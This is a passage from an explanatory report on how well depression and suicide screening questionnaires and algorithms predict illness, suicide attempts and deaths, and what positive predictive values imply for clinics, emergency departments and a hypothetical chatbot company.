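We still have to assume the true base rate, p, and the sensitivity. If 4% of the 8,301 people had major depression, or 332 people, then at 80% sensitivity the PHQ-9 would have flagged 266 of them. The PPV would be 266 of the 788 people flagged, or 34%. The table shows the PPV under other assumptions.

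| True base rate | PPV if sensitivity is 80% | PPV if sensitivity is 60% | Specificity implied by 80% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 13% | 92% |
| 4% | 34% | 25% | 93% |
| 6% | 51% | 38% | 95% |
| 8% | 67% | 51% | 97% |

So the simple calculation may well understate the PPV, but by how much depends on how common depression is, which is usually what a PHQ-9 survey is meant to measure.

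Köse and colleagues tried to estimate the base rate with a Bayesian model, which starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. For the PHQ-9's accuracy, they started from the pooled results of Negeri and colleagues. When they assumed nothing about the base rate, a cutoff of 13 gave an estimate of 3.9%, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 12.7%. A cutoff of 5 gave 16%, with an interval from 0.3% to 87.8%, which is so wide that it is almost useless.

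Their most informative starting assumption was that the base rate was probably around 5% and almost certainly below 10%. With a cutoff of 12, this gave an estimated base rate of 4.1%, with an interval from 1.3% to 8.2%. Much of the extra precision comes from the assumption rather than the survey. Even so, with a sensitivity of 80%, that interval would put the PPV of a score of 10 or more anywhere from 11% to 69%.

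We can learn little from the survey about the PHQ-9's sensitivity, because nobody interviewed the people who scored below the cutoff. Köse and colleagues recommend giving diagnostic interviews to a subsample in future surveys, but this would be expensive. In the example with a 4% base rate, the PHQ-9 misses 66 people with depression among the 7,513 people with negative results. Researchers would have to interview more than 1,100 people with negative results to find ten missed cases. Another 1,392 adults in the survey did not answer every PHQ-9 question. If people with severe depression were more likely to skip questions, the true base rate is higher than the rate estimated from the completed forms.

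### When surveys report positive screens as depression

Official statistics often count everyone who scores 10 or more on the PHQ-9 as depressed. *Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults* (Brody and Hughes, 2025), published by the US National Center for Health Statistics, gives the latest NHANES figures. It uses this definition and reports that 13.1% of Americans aged 12 and over had depression in a given two-week period between August 2021 and August 2023. If 5% actually had major depression and the PHQ-9 detected 80% of them, 31% of the positive results would be correct. If 8% had it, 49% would be correct.

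The share of people scoring 10 or more has risen by more than half since 2013–2014, when it was 8.2%. Some of that rise may reflect a change in method. From 2021, participants answered the questions on a computer with recorded audio, and people may admit to more symptoms that way than to an interviewer. A chatbot company would also collect answers on a screen, so the newer figure may be the better estimate of how many users would score 10 or more.

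The share of people who screen positive also varies greatly between groups. It was 26.5% among girls and young women aged 12 to 19, compared with 8.7% among people aged 60 and over. By income, it was 22.1% among people below the poverty line and 7.4% among those with the highest incomes. Some of this variation must reflect real differences in depression, but the survey data cannot be used to determine how much. The pooled accuracy studies covered only adults, so they cannot be used to estimate how many of the teenagers' positive results were false.

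The threshold also greatly affects how many people screen positive. *Symptoms of Anxiety and Depression Among Adults* (2024), which used a different federal survey and an eight-question version of the form, found that 21.4% of adults had at least some symptoms of depression in 2022. That figure does not estimate how many people had a depressive disorder.

Researchers have measured the overestimate by giving the same people both the questionnaire and a clinical interview. *Depression prevalence based on the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale* (Lyubenova, Neupane and colleagues, 2020) cites an analysis of 9,242 people in 44 studies, in which 25% scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 but only 12% had major depression according to the SCID interview. This is close to what the pooled accuracy figures imply, since a questionnaire with 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity would flag 23% of people if 12%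 had major depression.

Choosing a different cutoff does not reliably solve this problem. The same analysis found no PHQ-9 cutoff that consistently matched the interviews across studies. Lyubenova and colleagues found something similar with the Edinburgh scale, a depression questionnaire for pregnant women and new mothers. A cutoff of 14 gave the same average prevalence as the interviews, 9.0%, but its estimates for individual studies were off by an average of 5.1 percentage points.

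The mistake is common in research too. Lyubenova and colleagues cite a review of meta-analyses of depression prevalence, which covered 2,094 studies. Of these, 77% used screening or rating questionnaires, and only 13% relied entirely on validated diagnostic interviews. Average prevalence was 31% in meta-analyses based only on questionnaires and 17% in those based only on interviews. The studies covered different groups of people, so questionnaires may not account for the whole gap.

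A chatbot company would make the same error if it reported the share of its users scoring 10 or more as the share with depression.

### Who the false positives are

People with false positives are not necessarily well. In the original study, about half of them had a lesser depressive disorder.

Others have a different mental illness. Kohrt and colleagues say that generalised anxiety, post-traumatic stress, alcohol or drug problems, and psychosis can all produce a high score. So can physical illnesses such as anaemia, an underactive thyroid and infections, because tiredness, poor sleep and loss of appetite are symptoms of many diseases. Kohrt and colleagues compare the PHQ-9 to a thermometer, which can show that someone has a fever but not what is causing it.

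Some people who screen positive are reacting to a bereavement or another painful event. Lyubenova and colleagues point out that questionnaires like these do not establish whether symptoms are an expected response to a loss, and do not cover medical history. A recently widowed man who sleeps badly, eats little and cannot concentrate may score well above 10.

People also misread the form. The PHQ-9 asks how often people have been "bothered by" each problem, but the answer options cover only frequency. Panayiotou, Razum and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation Issues With the Patient Health Questionnaire Instructions*, asked people to imagine that they overslept nearly every day and were comfortable with it. The correct answer to the question about sleeping too much is then "not at all", which scores 0. Of 503 people in a general sample recruited online, 55% gave this answer and 40% chose "nearly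 every day", which scores 3. In a second sample of 349 people with symptoms of depression, only 15% of those who answered were correct.

Panayiotou and colleagues asked the general sample how they had filled in the eight-question version of the form. Only 21% said they had answered mainly based on how often the problems bothered them, almost half had gone by how often the problems occurred, and the rest had considered both. Drug side effects could cause the same confusion. *Patient Health Questionnaire can be confusing to participants*, a report by Becker's Behavioral Health, gives the example of people who lose their appetite while taking GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. Someone who is pleased to be eating less may still report a poor appetite nearly every day.

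It is unclear how many false positives result from misreading the instructions. Panayiotou and colleagues found that total scores did not differ significantly between people who read them in different ways, so there is no sign that misreading raises scores overall. Misreading could still push some individuals over the cutoff and keep others below it. *A single emphasized word changed PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores* (epocrates, 2026) summarises a randomised trial of 200 American adults with depression or anxiety. Emphasising one word in the instructions changed scores enough that it might move some patients across the usual severity thresholds.

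Many people with false positives may still need help. In the latest NHANES figures, 87.9% of people who scored 10 or more said their symptoms made it at least somewhat difficult to work, manage things at home or get along with others. If two-thirds of the people who scored 10 or more did not have major depression, at least four in five of those false positives would have reported some difficulty, even if everyone who reported no difficulty was a false positive. Most people who scored 10 or more chose only "somewhat difficult", though, and about 31% chose "very" or "extremely" difficult.

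Kohrt and colleagues argue that a diagnosis made by a health worker in a poorer country can be "good enough" without being exactly right. The recommended treatments for depression and anxiety there largely overlap, so a health worker who mistakes an anxiety disorder for depression may still give the patient suitable treatment. By the same reasoning, a false positive for major depression on the PHQ-9 could lead someone with anxiety to useful care.

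This argument is much weaker when someone needs a different treatment. Someone with an underactive thyroid needs a blood test and medication. Kohrt and colleagues say that precise diagnosis matters more for psychosis, because antipsychotic drugs can seriously harm people who do not need them. Kohrt and colleagues also assume that a health worker will see the patient and consider what is wrong. A company that has only a PHQ-9 score cannot tell whether a user is depressed, anxious, anaemic or grieving.

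## What suicide scales detect and what they predict

Organisations use depression questionnaires to detect whether a person has an illness now. They use suicide scales for at least four purposes: to detect current suicidal thoughts, and to predict a suicide attempt in the next few weeks, an attempt in the next year, or death by suicide. Each of these has its own base rate and needs its own reference standard. An interview on the same day can confirm current thoughts. To count later attempts, researchers have to contact people again or search hospital records, which omit untreated attempts. To count deaths, they need an official register and a very large sample.

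### One answer, several predictive values

*Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* (Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues, 2022) covers 120,398 visits by 83,394 adults to Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Staff asked the C-SSRS screener questions at each visit, and the researchers searched the centre's records for diagnosis codes showing suicidal ideation or a suicide attempt in the following 30 days. The centre treated any wish to be dead, suicidal thought or past suicidal behaviour as at least a mild positive. Of the visits with a positive result, 16% were followed by a record of suicidal ideation and 2.6% by a record of an attempt.

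Both PPVs come from the same patients' answers and the same 30-day follow-up. The screener was, if anything, more sensitive to attempts (69%) than to ideation (59%), but its PPV for attempts was much lower because only 0.17% of visits preceded a recorded attempt, compared with 1.23% for ideation. Both PPVs are probably too low, since some patients may have gone to another hospital or told nobody.

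The 16% includes only ideation that a clinician recorded after the screening, so it is also not the PPV for thoughts on the day of screening. The ASQ's PPV of 39% among medical and surgical patients is a better guide for current thoughts.

The base rate of attempts also varied widely within Vanderbilt. Patients had a recorded attempt within 30 days after 27 of 2,413 psychiatric emergency visits (1.1%) and 7 of 32,582 day-surgery visits (0.02%). If the screener were equally accurate in both groups, its PPV would be about 15% in the psychiatric emergency department and 0.3% in day surgery. The 15% is certainly too high, because many more psychiatric patients who never make an attempt would screen positive.

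*Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version* (Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues, 2022) counted suicides among all 18,684 patients who came for assessment at Stockholm's only psychiatric emergency department over 20 months. Thirteen died by suicide within a week of screening, 30 within a month and 107 within a year, including deaths where the intent was undetermined. A cutoff of 3 or more out of 5 for ideation best separated these patients from the rest. A score of 3 means the person had at least thought about how they might attempt suicide. In the ratings staff recorded, 3,776 patients met the cutoff, of whom seven died by suicide within a week, 15 within a month and 37 within a year.

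| Positive result | Outcome | Time | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any positive answer, Vanderbilt | Recorded suicidal ideation | 30 days | 16% |
| Any positive answer, Vanderbilt | Recorded suicide attempt | 30 days | 2.6% |
| Score of 3 or more, Stockholm | Death by suicide | 7 days | 0.2% |
| Score of 3 or more, Stockholm | Death by suicide | 31 days | 0.4% |
| Score of 3 or more, Stockholm | Death by suicide | 1 year | 1.0% |

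In Stockholm, the screener was less accurate over longer follow-up periods. Its sensitivity fell from 57% for deaths within a week to 41% for deaths within a year, which makes sense because its questions cover the past month. The PPV still rose, because eight times as many people died within a year as within a week. No cutoff had a PPV above 1.2% for any period.

Treatment may have lowered the PPVs. If staff admit someone who scores high, and this prevents a suicide, the person counts as a false positive although the warning was correct. About half of the patients who scored 3 or more went straight into hospital, but the study can't show how often this prevented a suicide. Over the year, 24 of the admitted patients and 13 of those not admitted died by suicide, a difference that could be due to chance or to staff admitting the people they were most worried about. Prevention would have to be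 extraordinarily effective to explain most of the false positives, since more than 3,700 of the 3,776 patients did not die by suicide within the year.

The screener's developers described the same results very differently. Columbia Lighthouse Project's *Columbia Screen Robustly Predicts Death by Suicide in Swedish ER’s* emphasises that people above the cutoff had between double and almost four times the odds of dying by suicide. This is correct and compatible with a PPV of 0.2%, because the risk is so small that it remains very small even when multiplied by four. The summary also refers to 67 patients who died, but this seems to be a mistake for 44. Bjureberg and colleagues estimated that 7 people above the cutoff died within a week, 16 within a month and 44 within a year. These add up to 67, but the periods overlap, so the sum counts anyone who died in the first week three times.

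### Item 9 as a suicide screen

Many clinics rely on item 9 of the PHQ-9, which covers thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm, instead of a suicide scale. They often ask it only of people who first report enough low mood or loss of interest on a two-question version of the form, so someone who is suicidal but does not report those symptoms never sees the question.

*Improving Suicide Risk Screening to Identify the Highest Risk Patients* (Bryan, Allen and colleagues, 2021) tested how well item 9 predicts suicidal behaviour. Of 2,744 adults recruited from the waiting rooms of six US military primary care clinics, 262 reported the thoughts it asks about on at least several days. Interviewers who did not know participants' item 9 answers phoned them after 6 and 12 months to ask whether they had attempted suicide and when the first attempt had happened. Attempts that the person or somebody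 else had stopped at the last moment also counted.

Thirteen people reported suicidal behaviour in the 30 days after screening, and 28 in the first 90 days. Among those who had screened positive on item 9, 4.1% reported it within 30 days. Five of the 13 had screened negative, so item 9 missed more than a third of them. These figures are rough because there were few cases and the researchers estimated outcomes statistically for the 35% of participants with missing follow-up data.

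The 4.1% is also high compared with earlier research. Bryan and colleagues cite two studies in which about 200 people screened positive without attempting suicide for every one who did, a PPV of about 0.5%. Their own study defined attempts more broadly, including those that the person abandoned or someone interrupted, so its PPV for completed attempts alone would have been lower.

They also tried to improve on item 9 by adding a question from the Suicide Cognitions Scale, which measures beliefs common among suicidal people. They left out statements containing the word "suicide", because patients often underreport suicidal thoughts for fear of the consequences. The best remaining statement was about being unable to imagine anyone withstanding "this kind of pain". Among people who were positive on both questions, 7.6% reported suicidal behaviour within 30 days, and the combination missed no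 more cases than item 9 alone.

That is nearly double the PPV, but the result needs repeating in another sample. The researchers compared 16 statements and picked the best performers using the same 13 cases, so some of the improvement is probably luck, as with PHQ-9 cutoffs chosen in small samples. Even if it holds, more than nine in ten people flagged would not act within the month.

Item 9 also flags different people than a direct suicide questionnaire does. *Limitations of screening for depression as a proxy for suicide risk* gave the PHQ-9, the ASQ and a longer suicidal ideation questionnaire to 727 adults on medical and surgical wards in four hospitals. Of the 116 who screened positive for suicide risk, 73 (63%) did not report suicidal thoughts on item 9, and 36 (31%) screened negative for depression. The ASQ also counts past attempts, and a person who made one 20 years ago can truthfully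 answer "not at all" to item 9, so the result does not mean that item 9 misses 63% of people with suicidal thoughts. But past attempts are among the better predictors of later suicide, and the PHQ-9 does not cover them.

### Fifty years of prediction studies

Carter and colleagues combined 128 evaluations of suicide prediction instruments from 70 studies published between 1966 and 2014. Most of the instruments were questionnaires and scoring rules, and some were biological tests. Of the people rated as high risk, 5.5% later died by suicide (95% confidence interval 3.9% to 7.9%), compared with 3.7% for psychological scales alone. Of the people rated as high risk, 26% later self-harmed, which can include acts without any wish to die. Follow-up ranged from a few months to more than ten years, and was most often one year.

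The people in these studies were already at very high risk before they were tested. In 37 of the 70 studies, the participants had recently harmed themselves or had suicidal thoughts, and in another 29 they were psychiatric patients. Only four studied other groups. A PPV of 26% for self-harm therefore needs to be compared with how often such patients harm themselves again regardless of their score. In the 16 evaluations with the lowest risk of bias, the PPV for self-harm was 16.1%. In another review, 16.3% of all patients treated in hospital for self-harm harmed themselves again. These figures come from different studies, but they suggest that a "high risk" label may have given clinicians almost no information beyond what they knew from the patient's reason for being in hospital.

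In the general public, the PPV for suicide would be far lower than 5.5%. Suppose a scale has that PPV among patients discharged after self-harm, about 2% of whom die by suicide within a year. Its likelihood ratio is just under 3. With the same ratio in a population with 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year, the PPV would be 0.04%, or about 1 suicide within a year for every 2,500 people who screen positive.

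Most screeners rely on suicidal thoughts, but many people who die by suicide had not reported any when previously assessed. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* pooled 71 studies with 4.7 million participants, of whom 5,811 died by suicide. Of those who died, 41% had expressed suicidal thoughts at an earlier assessment. In the 13 studies outside psychiatric care, which covered primary care, the general population, prisons and the armed forces, only 22% had.

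| | Psychiatric patients | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for later suicide | 46% | 22% |
| Specificity | 81% | 96% |
| PPV | 3.9% | 0.3% |

Suicidal thoughts were associated with roughly three to four times the odds of suicide in both groups, although the researchers had expected them to be a better guide in people with fewer other risk factors. Among people outside psychiatric care who died by suicide, some of the 78% who had not reported suicidal thoughts may still have had them. They may have denied the thoughts when asked, or developed them later, since follow-up averaged about nine years in the studies that measured PPV. Results also varied so much between studies, with sensitivities from 0 to 97%, that the averages are a poor guide to any particular setting. Suicide plans had a stronger association with suicide, at 8.5 times the odds, but only four studies looked at them.

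*Tools to Detect Risk of Death by Suicide* (Riblet, Matsunaga and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 instruments for adults and found that most had a likelihood ratio of 2 or less. The C-SSRS screener was one of the few exceptions. Among patients leaving a general emergency department, a positive result had a likelihood ratio of 10.3 for suicide within three months. Among psychiatric emergency patients in Stockholm, the ratio was only 2.3 over a week and 1.7 over a year. The studies used different scoring rules, but the spectrum effect probably explains much of the gap, because suicidal thoughts are common among psychiatric emergency patients who do not go on to die by suicide, and much rarer among general emergency patients.

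The same general emergency study gave a negative likelihood ratio of 0.7, so screening negative lowered a patient's odds of suicide by only about 30%. The two ratios together imply that the screener identified about a third of the patients who died. *Suicidal ideation is insensitive to suicide risk after emergency department discharge* (2021) reports a sensitivity of 18% for suicide within a month in another large group of emergency patients, though only 11 patients died.

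### What this means for 100,000 adults

Suppose 100,000 adults from the general population complete a suicide scale with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. Suppose also that 14 of them will die by suicide in the next year, close to the US rate that Bryan used, and that 600 (0.6%) will attempt suicide. If attempts are spread evenly over the year, 50 people will attempt suicide in the next month. The attempt rate is an assumption, since survey estimates depend on how the questions are worded.

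| Outcome | People affected | Correctly flagged | False positives | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt within a month | 50 | 30 | 9,995 | 0.3% |
| Attempt within a year | 600 | 360 | 9,940 | 3.5% |
| Suicide within a year | 14 | 8 | 9,999 | 0.08% |

The scale flags about 10,000 people. For every one who will die by suicide within the year, it flags about 1,190 who will not. It does not flag the other 90,000 or so, who include 5 or 6 of the 14 people who will die.

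A positive result still raises a person's estimated risk of suicide in the next year sixfold, from 14 in 100,000 to 84 in 100,000, but the chance that they will not die by suicide in that time remains above 99.9%.

The PPV for suicide deaths stays very low under different assumptions. The sensitivity of 22% and specificity of 96% found for suicidal ideation outside psychiatric care also give a PPV of about 0.08%. The scale would flag 4,000 people instead of 10,000, but they would include only 3 of the 14 who will die by suicide. The PPV for attempts depends much more on the assumed rate. It is 1.8% if 0.3% of adults attempt suicide in a year, and 6.8% if 1.2% do.

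### Do algorithms predict better?

Computer models can combine hundreds of facts from a patient's medical records, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and previous admissions, and don't need the patient to admit to anything. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of such models, covering 35 million records. In studies that followed a group of people over time, the models had an average sensitivity of 45% and specificity of 95% for suicide, and almost the same for hospital-treated self-harm. The models therefore classified as low risk more than half of the people who later died by suicide or were treated in hospital for self-harm.

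At the rates of suicide and self-harm in those studies, which were mostly of patients, the PPV was 6% for suicide and 17% for self-harm. For a general population with 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, the researchers calculated a PPV for suicide of between 0.06% and 0.10%, about the same as for the questionnaire in the example above. One of the studies they reviewed tested a model on 111,843 people from the South Korean general population. The model flagged 66% of those who died by suicide within a year and about a fifth of everyone else, and its PPV was 0.3%.

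Published results can look much better than this. Some researchers compare patients who harmed themselves with a similar number who did not, which makes the outcome artificially common and inflates the PPV. Average sensitivity for self-harm was 82% in studies of this kind, compared with 46% in studies that followed a whole group. Spittal and colleagues rated only 3 of the 53 studies as having a low risk of bias.

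They conclude that algorithms are no better than traditional scales. The PPVs for suicide were similar, at 6% for algorithms and 5.5% for traditional scales, but this doesn't prove the conclusion because the base rates in the two sets of studies may have differed. The Vanderbilt study is more informative because it tested both methods on the same visits. It measured how often each method scored a visit that preceded an attempt higher than one that did not. Chance would give 50%. For attempts within 30 days, the figure was 73% for the centre's algorithm and 82% for a model based on C-SSRS answers.

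Combining the two raised this to as much as 89%, but the improvement was mainly among patients at lower risk. Among the 5% of visits with the highest scores, the PPV for an attempt was 2.5% with the C-SSRS answers alone and 2.3% to 2.6% with the combinations. The algorithm seems to help most in sorting people whose answers show no sign of suicidal thoughts, which a questionnaire cannot do.

*Prospective validation of an electronic health record-based, real-time suicide risk model* tested the Vanderbilt algorithm on live predictions for 77,973 patients. In the highest-risk group, about one in 23 people flagged had suicidal ideation and one in 271 attempted suicide (PPVs of about 4% and 0.4%). On the same ranking measure, the algorithm scored 84% across the whole health system but only 63% among psychiatric inpatients. Much of its apparent accuracy may therefore come from distinguishing psychiatric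 patients from everyone else, which their doctors can already do.

Models will probably improve, but the low base rate of suicide will still limit their PPV. Spittal and colleagues calculated that an algorithm with a likelihood ratio of 50, at least five times the averages they found, would still have a PPV of only 0.5% for suicide in the general population. These algorithms also depend on medical records, which a chatbot company would not normally have.

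### Finding people who need a conversation

Supporters of suicide screening can reply that this judges the scales by the wrong standard. According to *The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2011), the C-SSRS was originally meant to assess suicidal ideation and behaviour in clinical trials. Someone who has been thinking about killing themselves is in distress and may need help now, whether or not they would ever have made an attempt. If a nurse finds out and talks to them about it, the screen was useful, even if that person is counted as a false positive because they were still alive a year later.

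Kelly Posner Gerstenhaber, one of the scale's developers, told Psychiatric News that many people with suicidal thoughts "suffer in silence" and do not seek help from mental health services. She wants organisations to screen all patients in every setting. Columbia Psychiatry's *A Simple Set of 6 Questions to Screen for Suicide* adds that organisations routinely send people to emergency departments on subjective grounds, and that unnecessary referrals can keep others from getting treatment. On this view, organisations that don't use a questionnaire, even an imperfect one, usually rely on someone's unstructured judgment instead.

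Much of this is right, and some researchers who report poor prediction agree. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* describes ideation as a weak test for later suicide, but says every patient who expresses it needs a careful clinical assessment. Bjureberg and colleagues think the C-SSRS screener could help staff start a structured conversation about suicide. They would use it only for decisions where false positives are acceptable, such as who should get a fuller assessment, a safety plan or a follow-up call. They do not think everyone with a high score should be admitted to hospital.

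The argument does not support using the same answers to sort people by their future risk, as the risk labels on the C-SSRS triage form do. The developers also promote the screener as a robust predictor of death. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises clinicians not to use scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm. Carter and colleagues describe its approach as a shift from assessing risk to assessing needs. A clinician can follow that advice and still ask every patient about suicidal thoughts.

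A low score is a particularly poor basis for a decision. Of the 107 Stockholm patients who died by suicide within a year, an estimated 63 had scored below the cutoff. Staff immediately admitted 28% of the patients whom the screener classed as low risk. They could do this because they had met the patients and could weigh the score against everything else they knew. An organisation that uses the score alone to decide who may use a service is relying on the scale as a predictor, and the case for using a score to start a conversation does not justify that.

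## Universal suicide screening in emergency departments

Many American hospitals now ask every emergency patient about suicidal thoughts, including people who came in with a sprained ankle. These programmes are the closest thing to a large test of universal screening. Regular staff ask the questions as part of routine care, some programmes have recorded hundreds of thousands of screenings, and researchers can search hospital and death records to see what happened to the patients.

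The main reason to screen everyone in emergency departments is that many people who die by suicide have recently seen a doctor about something else. *Universal Suicide Screening in the Hospital Setting* cites a sample of people who died by suicide, over 90% of whom had visited a medical provider in the year before their death. More than a fifth had been to an emergency department in the two months before.

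But suicide risk is much more common among emergency patients than in the general community, according to *Emergency Department Safety Assessment and Follow-up Evaluation 2 (ED-SAFE-2)*, the registration of a trial discussed below. The rate of positive screens also varies between hospital settings. Rogers, Sacco and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility and importance of universal suicide screening in a pediatric emergency department*, report that 16% of patients aged 10 to 18 at a Connecticut children's hospital screened positive on the ASQ. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Implementation of Universal Suicide Risk Screening for Youth* reports that only 3.6% of ASQ screenings were positive among patients aged 10 to 21 who were having surgery or other procedures. The hospitals and age ranges also differ, but the gap is large. A screener used on the general public would probably flag a smaller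 share of people than in an emergency department, and would have a lower PPV.

### From the first question to a decision

A nurse usually asks the questions when the patient arrives. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, nurses ask the C-SSRS questions face to face during triage, when staff decide how urgently each patient needs care. The centre sorts the answers into four colours, according to Wilimitis and colleagues. Green means no reported suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Red means the patient has had some intention of acting on suicidal thoughts, or has shown suicidal behaviour in the past three months. Yellow and orange cover everything in between. For any colour except green, the electronic record shows the clinician recommended next steps.

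*Universal Suicide Screening in the Hospital Setting* describes a southeastern medical centre that uses the ASQ. Nurses wait until unconscious patients are awake and lucid before asking the questions, and they ask a caregiver if the patient has a cognitive or developmental delay. If a patient on a medical ward screens positive, the nurse tells the doctor in charge and requests a psychiatric consultation. A psychiatry or psychology professional then asks about intentions, plans, past behaviour, and what might make the patient more or less safe.

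After this assessment, clinicians decide whether the patient can go home, needs a referral, or should go to a psychiatric hospital. Before going home, patients may write a safety plan with a clinician that lists steps to take in a suicidal crisis. At Parkland, a public hospital system in Dallas, moderate-risk and high-risk patients also leave with information about warning signs, crisis lines and local services, according to *Health system is thought to be first to provide universal suicide screenings*.

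Most positive screenings do not lead to a psychiatric hospital. At the southeastern centre, 2,735 screenings were positive in a year, and 615 patients, including any who had screened negative, went on to a psychiatric facility. At least three-quarters of the positive screenings therefore did not lead to such a facility, though some of those patients may have stayed on the centre's own psychiatric wards.

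### How many patients screen positive

Parkland began universal screening in 2015, and its policy is to screen every patient at every visit, whatever the visit is for. In an interview with Pew Charitable Trusts (2022), programme staff reported screening 18,000 to 20,000 patients a month in the emergency department, urgent care and inpatient units, and more than 25,000 in primary care clinics. The medical news site MDedge later put the total at more than 4.3 million.

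*Development and implementation of a universal suicide risk screening program* (Roaten, Johnson and colleagues) covers the first six months of screening, when staff used the C-SSRS screener at 328,064 adult visits. In the emergency department, 6.3% of screenings were positive, compared with 2.1% in outpatient clinics and 1.6% on inpatient wards. The emergency department accounted for more than 40% of all screenings, which implies at least 8,200 positive results there, or about 45 a day.

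| Patients | First questionnaire | Positive screenings |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut children's emergency department, ages 10–18 | ASQ | 16% |
| Southeastern medical centre, ages 12–24 | ASQ | 6.7% |
| Parkland emergency department, adults | C-SSRS | 6.3% |
| Surgery and procedures, ages 10–21 | ASQ | 3.6% |
| Southeastern medical centre, ages 25 and over | ASQ | 2.4% |
| Parkland outpatient clinics, adults | C-SSRS | 2.1% |
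| Parkland inpatient wards, adults | C-SSRS | 1.6% |

The 2.4% for adults at the southeastern centre is surprisingly low, since most of them were emergency patients and the ASQ counts a past suicide attempt however long ago it was. In a national survey that the same study cites, 5.3% of American adults reported suicidal ideation. *ReachCare Mobile Apps for Patients Experiencing Suicidality in the Emergency Department* reports that about one in eight general emergency patients disclose suicidal thoughts or behaviour when asked.

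The mix of answers is also odd. Of the 1,364 adults who screened positive, 804 were having thoughts of killing themselves at that moment. One would expect far more people with an old attempt and no current thoughts. Some patients may not have mentioned past attempts, or busy nurses may have rushed the questions. The share of patients who screen positive in routine use depends on how staff ask as well as on how many people are at risk.

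Universal screening finds people whom staff would not otherwise think to ask about suicide. *Evaluation of a Universal Suicide Risk Screening Program* covers nearly 1.3 million visits to a large non-profit health system over two years. Staff identified a high suicide risk at a larger share of visits after the programme began. About 24% of those high-risk visits were for something other than a behavioural health condition. The rest were for behavioural health conditions, which would probably have prompted questions about suicide anyway.

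### Children and adolescents

Young emergency patients screen positive much more often than adults, but the rate again depends on which patients staff screen. In the studies that Scudder and colleagues reviewed, 3% to 10% of young people who came for medical or surgical reasons screened positive on the ASQ, compared with 36% to 66% of those who came for psychiatric reasons.

*Assessment of Selective and Universal Screening for Suicide Risk* followed 15,003 young people at an emergency department that first screened only psychiatric patients and later screened everyone. The change more than doubled the number of at-risk patients staff identified, and patients who screened positive were more likely to return with a suicide-related problem.

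Nurses in the Connecticut programme gave everyone the ASQ. Patients who screened positive but had no suicidal thoughts at that moment then answered the C-SSRS screener. Only about 14% of patients needed this second step. Roughly a third of them scored as high risk on the C-SSRS, 15% as moderate risk, and almost half as low or no risk.

Rogers and colleagues then searched the hospital's records for suicide attempts in the next six months. Among patients who returned to the emergency department, the share treated for a possible attempt rose with each risk level.

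| Result at the first visit | Share of all screened patients | Possible attempt within six months, among those who returned |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | 83.9% | 1.5% |
| Low risk | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Moderate risk | 2.1% | 12.5% |
| High risk | 7.0% | 18.8% |

The researchers report a PPV of 15.3% for any positive result, but this leaves out the 60% of patients who never came back. If none of those patients attempted suicide, the PPV for everyone who screened positive was about 6%. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since some young people who attempted suicide will have gone to another hospital or had no treatment. But the researchers also counted some visits as possible attempts because the records contained both an injury and a related mental health diagnosis, so a few may have been accidents.

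The low-risk group shows the difficulty with using a second questionnaire. These patients had screened positive on the ASQ but then scored as needing little help on the C-SSRS. Yet those who returned were about six times as likely to have made a possible attempt as patients who had screened negative at the start. Rogers and colleagues think the low-risk group may need more than a list of local services, but providing that would nearly double the number of patients needing a fuller response, and most emergency departments don't have the staff to do it.

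The screening also missed a third of the returning patients who had made a possible suicide attempt, placing them in the minimal-risk group. Attempts were uncommon in that group, but it was more than five times the size of the other three combined.

### Suicides after a negative screen

The largest test of whether the C-SSRS screener predicts suicide after an emergency visit took place at Denver's public hospital. *Suicidal ideation is insensitive to suicide risk after emergency department discharge* linked 92,643 patients' answers to state records of deaths and hospital visits. The screener had flagged only two of the 11 patients who died by suicide within a month. *Does Suicide Screening in Triage Even Work?* (Smith, 2021), a summary for emergency doctors, adds that only one of the 11 had a psychiatric assessment during the visit.

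With so few deaths, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 0% to 41%. The one-year estimate is more precise but not much better. *New data on suicide risk assessment in the emergency department* (Simpson, Loh and Goans, 2021) gives a sensitivity of 27%, with a range of 16% to 38%. The screener did better with self-harm, identifying 53% of the patients who returned to an emergency department for it within a month.

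According to an editorial that Smith quotes, for every patient who died by suicide after a positive screen, 2.7 died after a negative one, and 196 screened positive and needed further assessment. That is a PPV of about 0.5%, which is still around six times the PPV calculated earlier for suicide within a year in the general population. The difference shows how much an emergency department's higher base rate helps.

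Simpson and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use the screener to guide any psychiatric services in emergency settings, which goes further than their results support. According to the original paper, the screener may inform a fuller assessment, and Gandhi and Simpson (2021), in *Journal Article Annotations*, acknowledge that a positive result was associated with a significantly higher risk. The Denver results do give hospitals good reason not to withhold help on the basis of a negative screen.

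Three-quarters of the Denver patients who screened positive and later died had died from causes other than suicide. In their letter, Simpson and colleagues note that people with serious mental illness face a high risk of death from heart disease, drug use and injuries, and they want emergency departments to do more about these risks. A positive screen could be a reason to offer addiction treatment, for example, even if it predicts suicide poorly.

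### Adding health records at Vanderbilt

Researchers at Vanderbilt tested whether medical records could make up for some of what patients don't say. Their model calculates a risk score as soon as someone registers for a visit, using the previous five years of diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital visits, along with the patient's age, sex, race and neighbourhood. Clinicians did not see the scores during the research.

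*Prospective validation of an electronic health record-based, real-time suicide risk model* reports that the model's highest-risk group included 23 people for each one with recorded suicidal ideation within 30 days and 271 for each one with a recorded suicide attempt. The researchers consider screening at these rates feasible because the score takes no staff time to produce, but following up with everyone in that group would take a good deal of staff time.

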